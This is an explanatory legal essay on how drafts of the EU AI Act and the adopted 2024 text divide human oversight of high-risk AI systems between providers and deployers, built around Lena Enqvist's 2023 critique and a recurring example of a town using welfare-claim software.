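# Lena Enqvist on how the EU AI Act divides human oversight between providers and deployers

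## How the drafts of the AI Act divided oversight, 2021 to 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which face its strictest duties short of a ban. Human oversight means that people supervise such a system in use to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

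Human oversight requires a system that a person can follow and stop, and a person to do so. The Act makes the provider, roughly the maker or seller, responsible for the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, responsible for the person. Lena Enqvist, an administrative lawyer at Umeå University in Sweden, examined this arrangement in a 2023 article and argued that it relies too much on providers. The Act was still in draft then, and the drafts differed on how much the deployer had to do.

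The three drafts were the European Commission's proposal and the positions that the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, and the elected European Parliament each adopted before negotiating a common text. The Council agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note written for those negotiations. Parliament's summary of its position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

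All three drafts have a preamble of recitals, which give reasons for the binding, numbered articles that follow. A court may use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Article 6 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) set out two ways an AI system could be classed as high-risk. The first applied if the system was a safety component of a product covered by listed EU legislation, or was itself such a product, and that legislation required an outside body to assess the product before sale. Typical products are machinery, toys and medical devices. The second applied if the system was listed in Annex III, which covered stand-alone systems that mainly affect fundamental rights. Examples in the recitals include software that scores creditworthiness,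 helps an authority decide whether to refuse or reclaim welfare benefits, sets priorities among emergency calls, assesses asylum applications or assists judges in applying the law.

A system's classification depended on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defined as the use the provider intended, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore had considerable influence over which duties applied to its own product.

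A provider was any person, company or public body that "develops an AI system or that has an AI system developed" in order to market it or put it into service under its own name or trademark. This included providers of free systems and providers based outside the EU, if they placed the system on the EU market. The deployer was the person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission called this party the "user", which was confusing because it usually meant an organisation rather than the employee operating the system. Parliament changed the term to "deployer" in 2023.

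Suppose a town buys software that recommends which welfare claims to refuse. The software company is the provider and the town is the deployer. The caseworker the town assigns to check the recommendations is the overseer, and the claimant has none of these roles. If the town had commissioned the software and run it under its own name, it would have been both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" included supply for one's own use.

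Under draft Article 28, a deployer became a provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, changed the system's intended purpose or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the deployer replaced the original provider and took on all of a provider's duties, including oversight. Parliament later added that the former provider must give the new one the technical documentation and other help it needs.

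### Why a product-safety law puts most duties on the provider

The Commission based its design on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for the sale of products. Under that scheme the law sets requirements, and the manufacturer designs the product to meet them, documents how it has done so and puts the product through a conformity assessment. The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark, and the product may circulate throughout the single market. National authorities police the market afterwards. Only the manufacturer can take the decisive steps, because they all come before sale, when there may not yet be a deployer. In recital 53 the Commission gave the further reason that one identifiable person should be responsible for placing the system on the market, whether or not that person designed it.

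For most stand-alone systems in Annex III, the provider would also carry out the assessment. The exception was remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features), where an independent body had to take part. The European Commission defended self-assessment by saying that the sector was very innovative and that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". It also let the provider choose the technical solutions, guided by standards or general engineering knowledge. The company selling the welfare software would therefore decide what oversight the software needed and then declare that it had met the requirement.

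This suits some products better than others. A guard on a lathe protects whoever works the lathe, but a review screen protects a welfare claimant only if a competent person looks at it and has the time and authority to disagree. The Commission saw part of this difficulty. In recital 58, it justified separate duties for deployers by citing the nature of AI systems and the need to monitor their performance "in a real-life setting".

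### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the 2021 proposal first required providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people could oversee them effectively while in use. Under its second paragraph, oversight was meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Oversight mattered most for the risks that remained after the provider had met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

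The third paragraph divided oversight between the provider and the user. The provider identified the oversight measures before sale, and these could be of two kinds. The first were measures that the provider built into the system before sale, where technically feasible. The second were measures "appropriate to be implemented by the user". A confirmation step that blocks an automatic refusal belongs to the first kind, and a rule that a second caseworker must review every refusal belongs to the second. The wording was "either one or all", so a provider could choose built-in measures alone.

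Whatever the mix, the measures had to enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate to the circumstances":

- fully understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to catch anomalies and malfunctions early;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
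- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, by a "stop" button or something similar.

A provider can install a stop button, but it has much less control over the first three items, which depend on how the deployer's employees think. It could influence them mainly by providing information. Article 13 required it to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, the document that accompanies the system and sets out its purpose, limits and proper use. Article 9(4) added training for deployers "where appropriate", and required due consideration of the knowledge, experience and education "to be expected by the user". The provider therefore had to judge its customers' competence, but no one had to make sure that the judgement was right.

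Article 14(5) went further for remote biometric identification, but it too set a requirement on the oversight measures. They had to be "such as to ensure" that the deployer did not act on an identification until at least two natural persons had verified and confirmed it. Article 12 required the system's logs to identify those persons. Article 16(a) made the provider responsible for the system's compliance with the whole chapter, including Article 14.

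### Article 29: following the instructions

Article 29 gave the deployer few duties. It had to follow the instructions for use and ensure that any input data it controlled were relevant to the system's intended purpose. It had to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions of use", suspend use and inform the provider or distributor if it had reason to think even correct use might create a risk, and interrupt use after a serious incident or malfunction. It also had to keep the logs it controlled and use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that other EU law required it to carry out.

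Article 29(2) protected the deployer's "discretion in organising its own resources and activities" when it carried out the oversight measures the provider had indicated. The town could decide which caseworkers checked the recommendations, how many did so and how long they had for each file.

No operative article of the 2021 text expressly obliged the deployer to appoint an overseer. Article 14 referred to "the individuals to whom human oversight is assigned" without stating who assigns it. An obligation could arise indirectly, through the provider's instructions. If the software company's instructions called for a trained caseworker to review each refusal, Article 29(1) bound the town to arrange the review. If the company relied on built-in measures alone, the instructions might not call for a review, and the town could then assign nobody without breaking an express rule. The deployer's duty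 to monitor the system did require people to do the monitoring, but the text set no qualifications for them, and a deployer can watch for malfunctions without reviewing individual decisions.

The European Commission's draft mentioned overseers' qualifications only in recital 48, which was not binding. Under the recital, oversight measures were to guarantee, "where appropriate", that overseers had "the necessary competence, training and authority to carry out that role". The provider was to identify those measures, but a software company that sells a system to a town does not hire the town's caseworkers and cannot give them authority to overrule the system's recommendations.

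### What the Council and Parliament changed

The Council of the European Union and the European Parliament each moved the matter into the binding text by adding a new paragraph 1a to Article 29. The Council's version is in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), and the Official Journal later printed Parliament's amendments as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

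| | European Commission, April 2021 | Council of the European Union, December 2022 | European Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's express duty to provide oversight | None | Art. 29(1a): "shall assign human oversight to natural persons"; Art. 29(4): "shall implement human oversight" | Art. 29(1a)(i): "implement human oversight", to the extent that the deployer controls the system |
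| Qualities of the overseer | Recital 48 only: competence, training, authority | Art. 29(1a): competence, training, authority | Art. 29(1a)(ii): competent, qualified, trained, with necessary resources; Art. 14(1): AI literacy, support, authority |
| Grasp of the system that the overseer must be able to reach, Art. 14(4)(a) | "fully understand" | "understand" | "be aware of and sufficiently understand" |

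The Council chose a simpler solution. It copied the three qualities from the recital almost word for word and made the deployer responsible for them, which put the duty on the party able to meet it. It also narrowed the provider's duties. Its Article 14(4) required the provider to supply the system "in such a way that" overseers could do their work, wording that emphasises the state of the system at handover. Its Article 9(2) limited the provider's risk management to risks that design, development or adequate technical information could reasonably mitigate. The Council also exempted policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check on biometric identification where the check was disproportionate under EU or national law.

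Parliament asked more of deployers than the Council did. Its most practical addition was probably the reference to resources, because a well-trained caseworker with two minutes per file would satisfy the Council's wording but oversee very little. However, Parliament's duty applied only "to the extent deployers exercise control" over the system, and a deployer running software on the provider's servers might argue that it has little control. Parliament also split the overseer's required qualities between articles. Authority was missing from Article 29(1a) but appeared in Article 14(1), in the chapter whose requirements providers had to meet. Deployers probably still had to give overseers authority, since they were to implement oversight "according to the requirements laid down in this Regulation", but the wording was open to dispute.

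The European Parliament enlarged the provider's role in countering automation bias. A new point in Article 16 required providers to ensure that overseers "are specifically made aware of the risk of automation or confirmation bias" (confirmation bias is the habit of favouring whatever fits one's existing view). The requirement gave providers a duty towards people they do not employ and may never meet. A related amendment to Article 13 made providers and deployers jointly responsible for a sufficient level of AI literacy.

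Parliament and the Council both kept the core rule of Article 14(3), under which the provider identifies the oversight measures, including those that the deployer carries out. Parliament also wanted oversight to take account of the specific risks, the level of automation and the context. Both texts kept the deployer's discretion under Article 29(2) and extended it to the new duties. Under either text, the town would have had to find a qualified caseworker, who would have worked from a list of measures that the software company had drawn up before the sale.

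## Enqvist's 2023 argument that the law trusts providers too much

Lena Enqvist is an associate professor who specialises in administrative law, the law on how public authorities act and decide. Her Umeå University staff page lists automation and AI in public decision-making among her subjects. From 2021 to 2025 she worked on HYDE, a project on human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decisions, where a system does part of the work and an official does the rest.

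Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asks who must oversee what, and when, under the AI Act. According to the abstract, the article examines the European Commission's proposal, so her criticism is best judged against that 2021 text, although the Council had adopted its own draft by 2023. She credits the Commission with the first general and sharply worded requirement for human oversight of AI in European law. She also finds gaps and ambiguities in it, and discusses the consequences if the law places "too much trust in providers" to make oversight of high-risk systems possible.

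The requirement was new because earlier EU law bound the organisation that makes a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that an organisation makes about a person by solely automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. As Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain in *Better together?*, it gives that person a right to obtain human intervention. Article 14 of the AI Act instead binds the company that made the software, which may never learn that the decision was made.

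### What people must oversee, and when

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but not what they must examine. They might check each output, the system's error rate over a year, or its effect on a particular group of claimants. Corrêa and colleagues think the omission fits a law that adjusts oversight to each system's features, risks and context. They also cite Enqvist for the point that people can oversee a system effectively only if it has good transparency features built in. The provider builds those features, so it largely determines what an overseer can examine. If welfare software displays "refuse" without giving reasons, a caseworker can reread the claimant's file but cannot tell where the software went wrong.

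The Act leaves the timing of oversight almost as open. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, and Corrêa and colleagues infer from the Act's rules on continuous risk management that oversight should run from first use to shutdown. But they agree with Enqvist that the Act does not make clear how long human intervention should last or what should trigger it. A caseworker might review every refusal, one in twenty, or only those that the software flags as doubtful. If the law does not specify which, the provider can decide through the system's design, and the deployer can decide only what the design leaves open.

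### The provider decides which oversight is possible

The text of the proposal shows several places where it relied too much on providers, though Enqvist's abstract does not list them. The first is the design of the system, where the provider identified the oversight measures before the sale, including those it left to the deployer.

Even a small design choice by the provider can restrict how a deployer carries out oversight. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a deployer that wants its overseers to assess a case before they see the system's output, so that the output does not sway them. If the provider's software displays the output first, the deployer cannot easily arrange this.

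*Striking the Balance*, Enqvist's separate study of automated benefits (2023), gives another example from Swedish social security. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency fully automates about 99% of its decisions on the national dental care subsidy. All its decision-making systems interrupt the automated process on certain signals, such as missing data or a low reliability score. The designers therefore decide which cases an official will see. If they set the reliability threshold too low, doubtful cases go through without review, however careful the officials are. Most of the agency's automated systems follow rules written by people rather than patterns learned from data, so the AI Act may not cover them all, but the point about design still applies.

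The 2021 proposal told providers to consider the knowledge to be expected of the deployer and the environment in which it would use the system, but did not require them to ask the deployer about either. Corrêa and colleagues find the same omission in the adopted Act, which does not require providers and deployers to cooperate in designing oversight. They argue that this weakens protection against discrimination, because a general design cannot cover every context in which deployers use the system, and weakens accountability, because the law may give a party tasks that it lacks the capacity to carry out. Corrêa and colleagues, not Enqvist, recommend that the two parties discuss oversight before the system is first used and that providers build interfaces that deployers can adjust.

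If the design made effective oversight impossible, the provider would be responsible. But that responsibility is only as strong as the test of compliance, which most providers of stand-alone systems would carry out themselves. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The welfare software would pass a checklist if it had a stop button and a warning about automation bias. In an experiment, testers would give caseworkers using the software some wrong recommendations and count how many they caught. The experiment would be a much better measure of whether a claimant is safe, but a provider assessing its own product has an obvious reason to prefer the checklist.

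### The instructions pass the provider's choices on

The deployer learned about the oversight measures from the instructions for use, and its duty was to follow them. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis of the proposal, points out that a provider willing to take regulatory risks could write instructions that did not demand rigorous oversight, and that a deployer that followed them would not be liable for the result. The provider also has a commercial reason to ask for little oversight, since a customer that buys software to save staff time will not welcome instructions that take up that time again.

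According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an earlier, leaked version of the proposal required providers to specify organisational measures as well as technical ones, and obliged deployers to follow them. One of these measures was to ensure that overseers could decide not to use a system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". A caseworker whose manager counts overrides as delays needs this protection more than another technical control. The published proposal dropped this measure and instead protected deployers' discretion over their own organisation.

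The leaked version would not have reduced the law's reliance on providers, because they would still have written the measures. But it would have required the instructions to cover the conditions in which people work, and made deployers accountable for ignoring those conditions. Under the published text, the provider was mainly responsible for inadequate instructions. The deployer still had a duty to monitor the system, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* suggests that people harmed by a system might rely on the deployer's duties when claiming damages under national law.

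### The deployer supplies the people

The 2021 proposal was least detailed about the parts of oversight that deployers controlled most. Article 14 required systems that people could oversee, but the proposal contained no express duty to appoint an overseer, so that ability could go unused. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for oversight failures, similarly interprets the adopted article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present.

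Suppose instead that the town appoints a caseworker and gives her two minutes for each file. She approves a wrongful refusal because she has no time to read the medical evidence. The software company can show that its product displayed the evidence and let her override the recommendation. The instructions set no minimum time, so the town can show that it followed them, and that the law left staffing to its discretion. Unless the town failed in its duty to monitor the system, it is hard to identify anyone who broke the 2021 proposal's oversight rules.

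Data protection law might help the claimant. Corrêa and colleagues cite guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former data protection advisory body, under which a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, or the review is a "token gesture". They also cite a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the automated screening of air passengers, which required member states to give the officials who review the results clear and precise rules. Both examples put the duty on the reviewer's employer. But the protection may be weaker for welfare claimants. Enqvist notes in her study of Swedish benefits that the GDPR allows national law to authorise solely automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and that states can make extensive use of this exception in social security.

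Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for treating the deployer as merely carrying out the provider's measures. They argue that the deployer, being free to organise its work, must also identify and test the overseers' tasks, because only the deployer knows what part the overseers play in its decisions. They want deployers to set out in protocols when overseers should intervene and for how long. They also think the Act could have required that overseers have enough time, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, and other work that treats lack of time as a reason oversight becomes merely symbolic.

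### The overseer works with what is left

Before a recommendation reaches the caseworker, other people have decided what she can see, when she sees it and how long she has. Corrêa and colleagues call overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and warn that the lack of organisational measures may burden them disproportionately.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, illustrates the mismatch. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of it, but the bias appears at the deployer's workplace, where the provider has no control over caseloads or managers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility as asymmetric. A warning in the software may make a caseworker aware of the bias, but it does not give her a reason to distrust a particular recommendation or time to look for one.

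More information does not always help either. Corrêa and colleagues review research in which people took the presence of an explanation as evidence that a system was competent and did not engage with its content. Explanations can even increase trust in a system that is malfunctioning. People also tend to perform badly when they must suddenly take over from a system that normally runs by itself. These findings complicate the link between transparency and oversight, for which Corrêa and colleagues cite Enqvist. Overseers need transparency, but a provider cannot secure good oversight just by supplying it. Corrêa and colleagues therefore recommend that deployers train overseers in the wider psychology of working with automated systems as well as in automation bias.

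The proposal placed its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. The overseer might still be held responsible for a bad decision by an employer or under national law, even if the real cause was the system's design or the staffing. The AI Act does not settle that question because it does not itself set rules on liability for damage.

### The case for putting the provider first

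The provider knows how it trained and tested the system, what its scores mean and where it performs badly. A town that buys the software can discover little of this for itself, and it usually cannot add a log or a stop function to someone else's product. The link between transparency and oversight is another reason to regulate providers, since a law that requires transparency to be built in must bind the party that builds the system. One good design also serves every customer, whereas a law that relied on deployers would leave hundreds of towns to solve the same problem. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency might manage, as it has one of the largest IT departments in the Swedish public sector, but a small municipality probably would not.

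This is a good reason to make the provider build the technical measures and explain the system's limits, but a weaker reason to let the provider decide how often a caseworker should review a refusal. That depends on the caseload, the claimants and the other evidence on file, all of which the town knows more about. Enqvist's concern about trust in providers applies most to deployers that buy a finished product. It is much weaker when an authority develops its own system, because the authority is then both provider and deployer and knows the software and the workplace.

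The provider is also better placed because it can act before anyone suffers harm, while an overseer often acts only after the system has produced a bad result. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's pre-sale controls, under which providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art, to the principles of precaution and proportionality. A defender of the proposal could also argue that it is entirely foreseeable that tired caseworkers will accept whatever the screen recommends, so a provider that ignored this would have failed to meet Article 14.

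That reply is stronger than it may seem, because it would allow an authority to reject a design that works only for an ideal overseer, and it would push providers towards features such as hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own view. But a provider can foresee that some towns will understaff their reviews and still be unable to prevent any particular town from doing so. The forecast may also go out of date. Corrêa and colleagues observe that a machine-learning system may adapt after deployment, so its provider needs to reassess the oversight measures. The provider can learn from deployers through the monitoring that the Act requires after sale, but by then the system is already making or shaping decisions about people.

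The last argument is that duties are easier to enforce against a provider. An authority can identify the provider, demand its documentation and order it to correct a fault for all its customers at once. Inspecting every town that uses the software would take far more staff. If the law divided responsibility for the design among many parties, each could blame another when the design failed. These are reasons to make a single provider responsible for the system, but they do not help with the two-minute review, where the design may be sound and the failure is the town's. The provider cannot correct that failure because it cannot hire caseworkers for its customers.

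Some scholars would change what the law requires rather than who must comply. *Beyond Human Oversight*, a book chapter on automated decisions in public administration, argues that legislators should concentrate on mandatory quality management instead of "creating false promises by relying too heavily on the concept of human oversight". Quality management means organised procedures for designing, testing and correcting a system, and it could catch a pattern of errors that no caseworker would notice in individual files. However, Article 17 of the proposal imposed it on providers, so shifting the emphasis from Article 14 to Article 17 as drafted would make the law depend on them even more.

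Enqvist's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to trusting the provider with matters it cannot control or that nobody else checks. It gives no good reason to relieve providers of their duties, since even an excellent caseworker can do little unless people can understand and stop the system. The 2021 proposal lacked a matching duty on the deployer to supply capable people with enough time, and a duty on both parties to work out the oversight measures together before first use. The Council and Parliament partly filled the first gap by placing express duties on deployers, but they left the choice of measures with the provider. Under the adopted text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider still identifies both the measures it builds in and those that the deployer is to carry out.

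## Who the overseer is under the Act adopted in 2024

The adopted Act closes one gap in the 2021 proposal by expressly requiring deployers to appoint someone to oversee the system. Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires them to assign human oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This rule will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. A town that buys welfare software will then be in breach if it assigns nobody to oversee it.

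The final text combines the Council's three qualities with Parliament's "support", but leaves out Parliament's reference to resources. The duty does not depend on the provider's instructions, so the town must find a qualified person even if the software company relies entirely on controls built into its product.

### The duty to appoint and the freedom to organise

Article 26(3) makes the duty "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures, which means that the duty leaves this freedom intact. A plausible reading is that the town may choose its overseers and arrange their work as it likes, provided that they end up with the four qualities. A literal reading would also let the town argue that Article 26(2) cannot affect how many caseworkers it employs or how long they spend on a file. That reading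 is less plausible because all four qualities require money or staff time, so it would leave very little of the duty.

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify what these must be necessary for. The best guide is Article 14(4), which lists what overseers must be able to do, from understanding the system to stopping it. The adopted list is slightly less demanding than the European Commission's 2021 draft. Overseers must be able to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, rather than "fully understand" them, and all five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

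The provider is responsible for Article 14(4) and the deployer for Article 26(2). Welfare software that displays the reasons for a refusal may satisfy the provider's obligation, but the town has not met its own if the caseworker knows too little benefits law to judge whether those reasons are good.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Competence probably includes knowledge of both the system and the work it supports. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of physicians, who are better at noticing a system's wrong diagnoses if they have substantial experience of diagnosing the disease themselves. Corrêa and colleagues add that overseers need to know about the people and places the decisions affect to recognise discrimination. The Act sets no qualification, examination or minimum experience. The deployer controls how competent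 the overseer is by choosing who it will be, but the provider influences how much competence is necessary, since a confusing interface takes more skill to use.

According to Recital 91, competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy", roughly the ability to use AI systems in an informed way. Article 4 has a separate literacy duty covering staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Cabral (2025), on the blog EU Law Analysis, warns against confusing that general duty with the one in Article 26(2).

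The distinction became more important in July 2026, when the EU weakened Article 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the amended article requires providers and deployers to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level. Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The amendment did not change Article 26(2). The town can therefore comply with Article 4 by running a course from which some employees learn little, but it cannot make any of them overseers if they still lack the necessary competence.

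Training has to cover the particular system to give overseers the abilities in Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later, though they note that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies. The town could put wrong recommendations into practice files. It would probably need help from the software company, which knows more about where its product fails, but only the town can release caseworkers from their normal duties for training.

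The Act does not specify who designs the training, how long it lasts or how often overseers must repeat it. *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, reports the European Commission's view that, under the general literacy duty, merely asking staff to read a system's instructions may often not be enough. Presumably it would not be enough for the overseer of a high-risk system.

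An overseer has authority if she can act on her own judgement and her decision takes effect. The provider must build the override function, and the deployer must allow her to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. The Act does not specify whether a caseworker may override a recommendation alone or needs her manager's approval. She might still have authority if she needs approval, but not if the manager always refuses.

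The preamble makes it unclear who must provide these qualities, because under Recital 73 the provider's measures should still guarantee them where appropriate. A deployer might cite this to blame the provider for an unqualified overseer, but a recital cannot override the deployer's express duty in Article 26(2).

Support is the least clear of the four. It could include technical help, a colleague to consult, a manager who backs reasonable overrides, and time. Time is the hardest to read into the text, since the Act sets no minimum and the legislators left out Parliament's reference to resources. Still, an overseer who has no time to read the file lacks the "necessary" support in any ordinary sense, even if a deployer might infer from the omission that the legislators meant to leave staffing alone. If the caseworker has two minutes for a file that takes twenty to read, the town probably breaches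 Article 26(2), whereas a breach was hard to identify under the 2021 proposal.

Proving the breach would still be difficult, because an authority would have no figure in the law to rely on. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* also points out that traditional compliance testing does not easily cover effective oversight. The deployer controls most forms of support, but the provider can reduce the workload. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select which outputs a person should review, for example by setting aside obviously fair evaluations of job applicants. The overseer then depends on the tool's selection and may never see the cases it wrongly set aside.

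### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) keeps the two-person check on remote biometric identification. It adds that both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and that each must verify the identification separately.

The article gives no reason for requiring two people, but one may be that two officers are less likely than one to confirm a false match. If each officer would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm the same false match only one time in a hundred. However, a correct match also fails if either officer rejects it.

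In practice the two officers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Separate checks prevent one officer from copying the other, but both look at the same images and may know that the system has reported a match. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of influence anchoring, where a person who has seen a system's output pays more attention to information that agrees with it.

The provider must design for this rule, even though the officers work for the deployer. The provider can program the software to block further steps until two people have logged in and each entered a confirmation, but whether the second officer studies the images before confirming depends on how the deployer trains and supervises its staff.

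The adopted text also keeps the Council's exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception is wide, and a wrong identification in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26(10) still gives some protection when police use a system to identify people after the event, for instance from recorded footage. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. But Article 26(10) does not specify how many people must check the output or how thoroughly.

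### The caseworker, her supervisor or a team

For other systems, the Act does not say whether the overseer should be the employee who decides each case, a separate supervisor or a team. "Natural persons" could mean any of them. Laux, who wrote the study of automation bias with Ruschemeier, distinguishes overseers by whether they can influence the original decision. First-degree overseers take part in making it, while second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards, for example through an audit or an appeal. In the town, the caseworker who accepts or rejects each recommendation is a first-degree overseer, and a senior official who later checks a sample of refusals is a second-degree one.

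Article 14(4) includes work for both the caseworker and the senior official. The caseworker is the obvious person to disregard a bad recommendation. The senior official is more likely to detect an anomaly, because a caseworker who sees forty files a week may not notice that the software refuses disabled claimants unusually often. Parliament wanted Article 14(1) to provide for thorough investigation after an incident as well, but the adopted paragraph mentions only the period when the system is in use. That does not rule out the senior official, who can check last month's refusals while the software is producing new ones. But the town would be unwise to rely on her alone, because Article 14(2) aims to prevent harm as well as minimise it, and some claimants would lose their benefits before she saw their files.

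Making the caseworker the overseer takes the least extra work, since she already has the file open. But her two roles may conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting candidates who appear weaker. A caseworker whose employer judges her by the number of files she closes has a similar problem, because every override takes time.

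Courts face the same choice, as *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) explains. A court that deploys a high-risk decision support system might assign oversight to the judges who use it, since they already review each output and decide whether to follow it. The study considers judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that oversight is too big a task for them alone. It proposes another way of involving judges that would satisfy the Act and more reliably protect judicial values and fundamental rights.

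*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, who may lack full control over the systems. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies for both design and review.

Few professionals have more formal authority over a decision than a judge, so these conclusions apply even more strongly to a junior caseworker. Someone with the authority to reject one output does not necessarily see all the others or have the power to get the system changed. This is a good argument for a team in which the caseworker reviews individual recommendations, a supervisor looks for patterns and someone with technical knowledge investigates faults. Article 26(2) permits this. The deployer would need to make clear who may stop the system, or each member might assume that another will do it.

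### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions, each to a degree that suits the context. The table compares these conditions with the adopted text.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What the Act provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
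| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | Authority, Art. 26(2); override and stop functions, Art. 14(4)(d) and (e) | Whether the deployer acts on her decisions |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to avert it | Competence and training, Art. 26(2); understanding and interpretation, Art. 14(4)(a) and (c) | How much time she has to use that knowledge |
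| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Possibly support, Art. 26(2); awareness of automation bias, Art. 14(4)(b) | Fatigue, boredom and workload |
| Fitting intentions | A genuine aim to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | No direct equivalent | Targets or loyalties that discourage overrides |

In their own comparison, Sterz and colleagues find that Article 26(2) requires epistemic access and causal power. They also think the override and stop functions in Article 14(4) reflect a need for self-control. That reading seems generous, because a stop button doesn't keep its operator alert. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Short shifts or rotation might help, but a lawyer would have to argue that the word "support" covers them.

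The Act does least about overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that it regulates actions rather than motives, though they expect its heavy penalties to encourage compliance. Since the Act's oversight duties bind providers and deployers, the penalties influence an overseer mainly through her employer, which may itself set the targets that discourage overrides.

They also imagine a racist overseer who overturns a university admissions system's high rankings of people of colour. This person could be competent, trained, authorised and well supported, which would enable them to do more damage. Discrimination law might punish the conduct, but Article 26(2) does not expressly require the university to consider the person's motives or conflicts of interest before appointing them.

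### Accountability and blame

Corrêa and colleagues present accountability as one of the main reasons to have people oversee AI. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it cannot compensate a victim. If a doctor must review and confirm a system's diagnosis, the doctor can explain the decision and may be legally liable if it is a bad one. The prospect of liability may also make the doctor more careful.

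However, Corrêa and colleagues' warning about tasks beyond a party's capacity applies here too. Naming the caseworker makes it easy to find someone to blame and may distract from the software company and the town, which set the conditions of her review.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. The caseworker could override the recommendation, but she could not learn in two minutes that it was wrong, so she was not responsible for failing to correct it. The town was responsible if it knew that reviews were too short and could have lengthened them. If the caseworker had found the error and ignored it, she would have been responsible, possibly along with the town, since they allow for shared responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating this as a model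 for legal liability, which differs between countries and areas of law.

The Act's wording fits this division fairly well. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight but does not transfer the deployer's own duties to the overseer. After appointing a caseworker, the town must still monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to suspect a relevant risk, and Article 26(5) now requires it to inform the authorities as well as the provider or distributor. But the caseworker's employer might still discipline her under national employment law, and the Act's oversight rules contain no express protection against that.

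Accountability can also change how overseers behave. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but may also avoid overriding an output if they must file a report for each override and fear they cannot defend their reasons. Approving the recommendation is then safer for the caseworker, even when it is worse for the claimant. The town could reduce this imbalance by also asking her to justify a sample of approvals.

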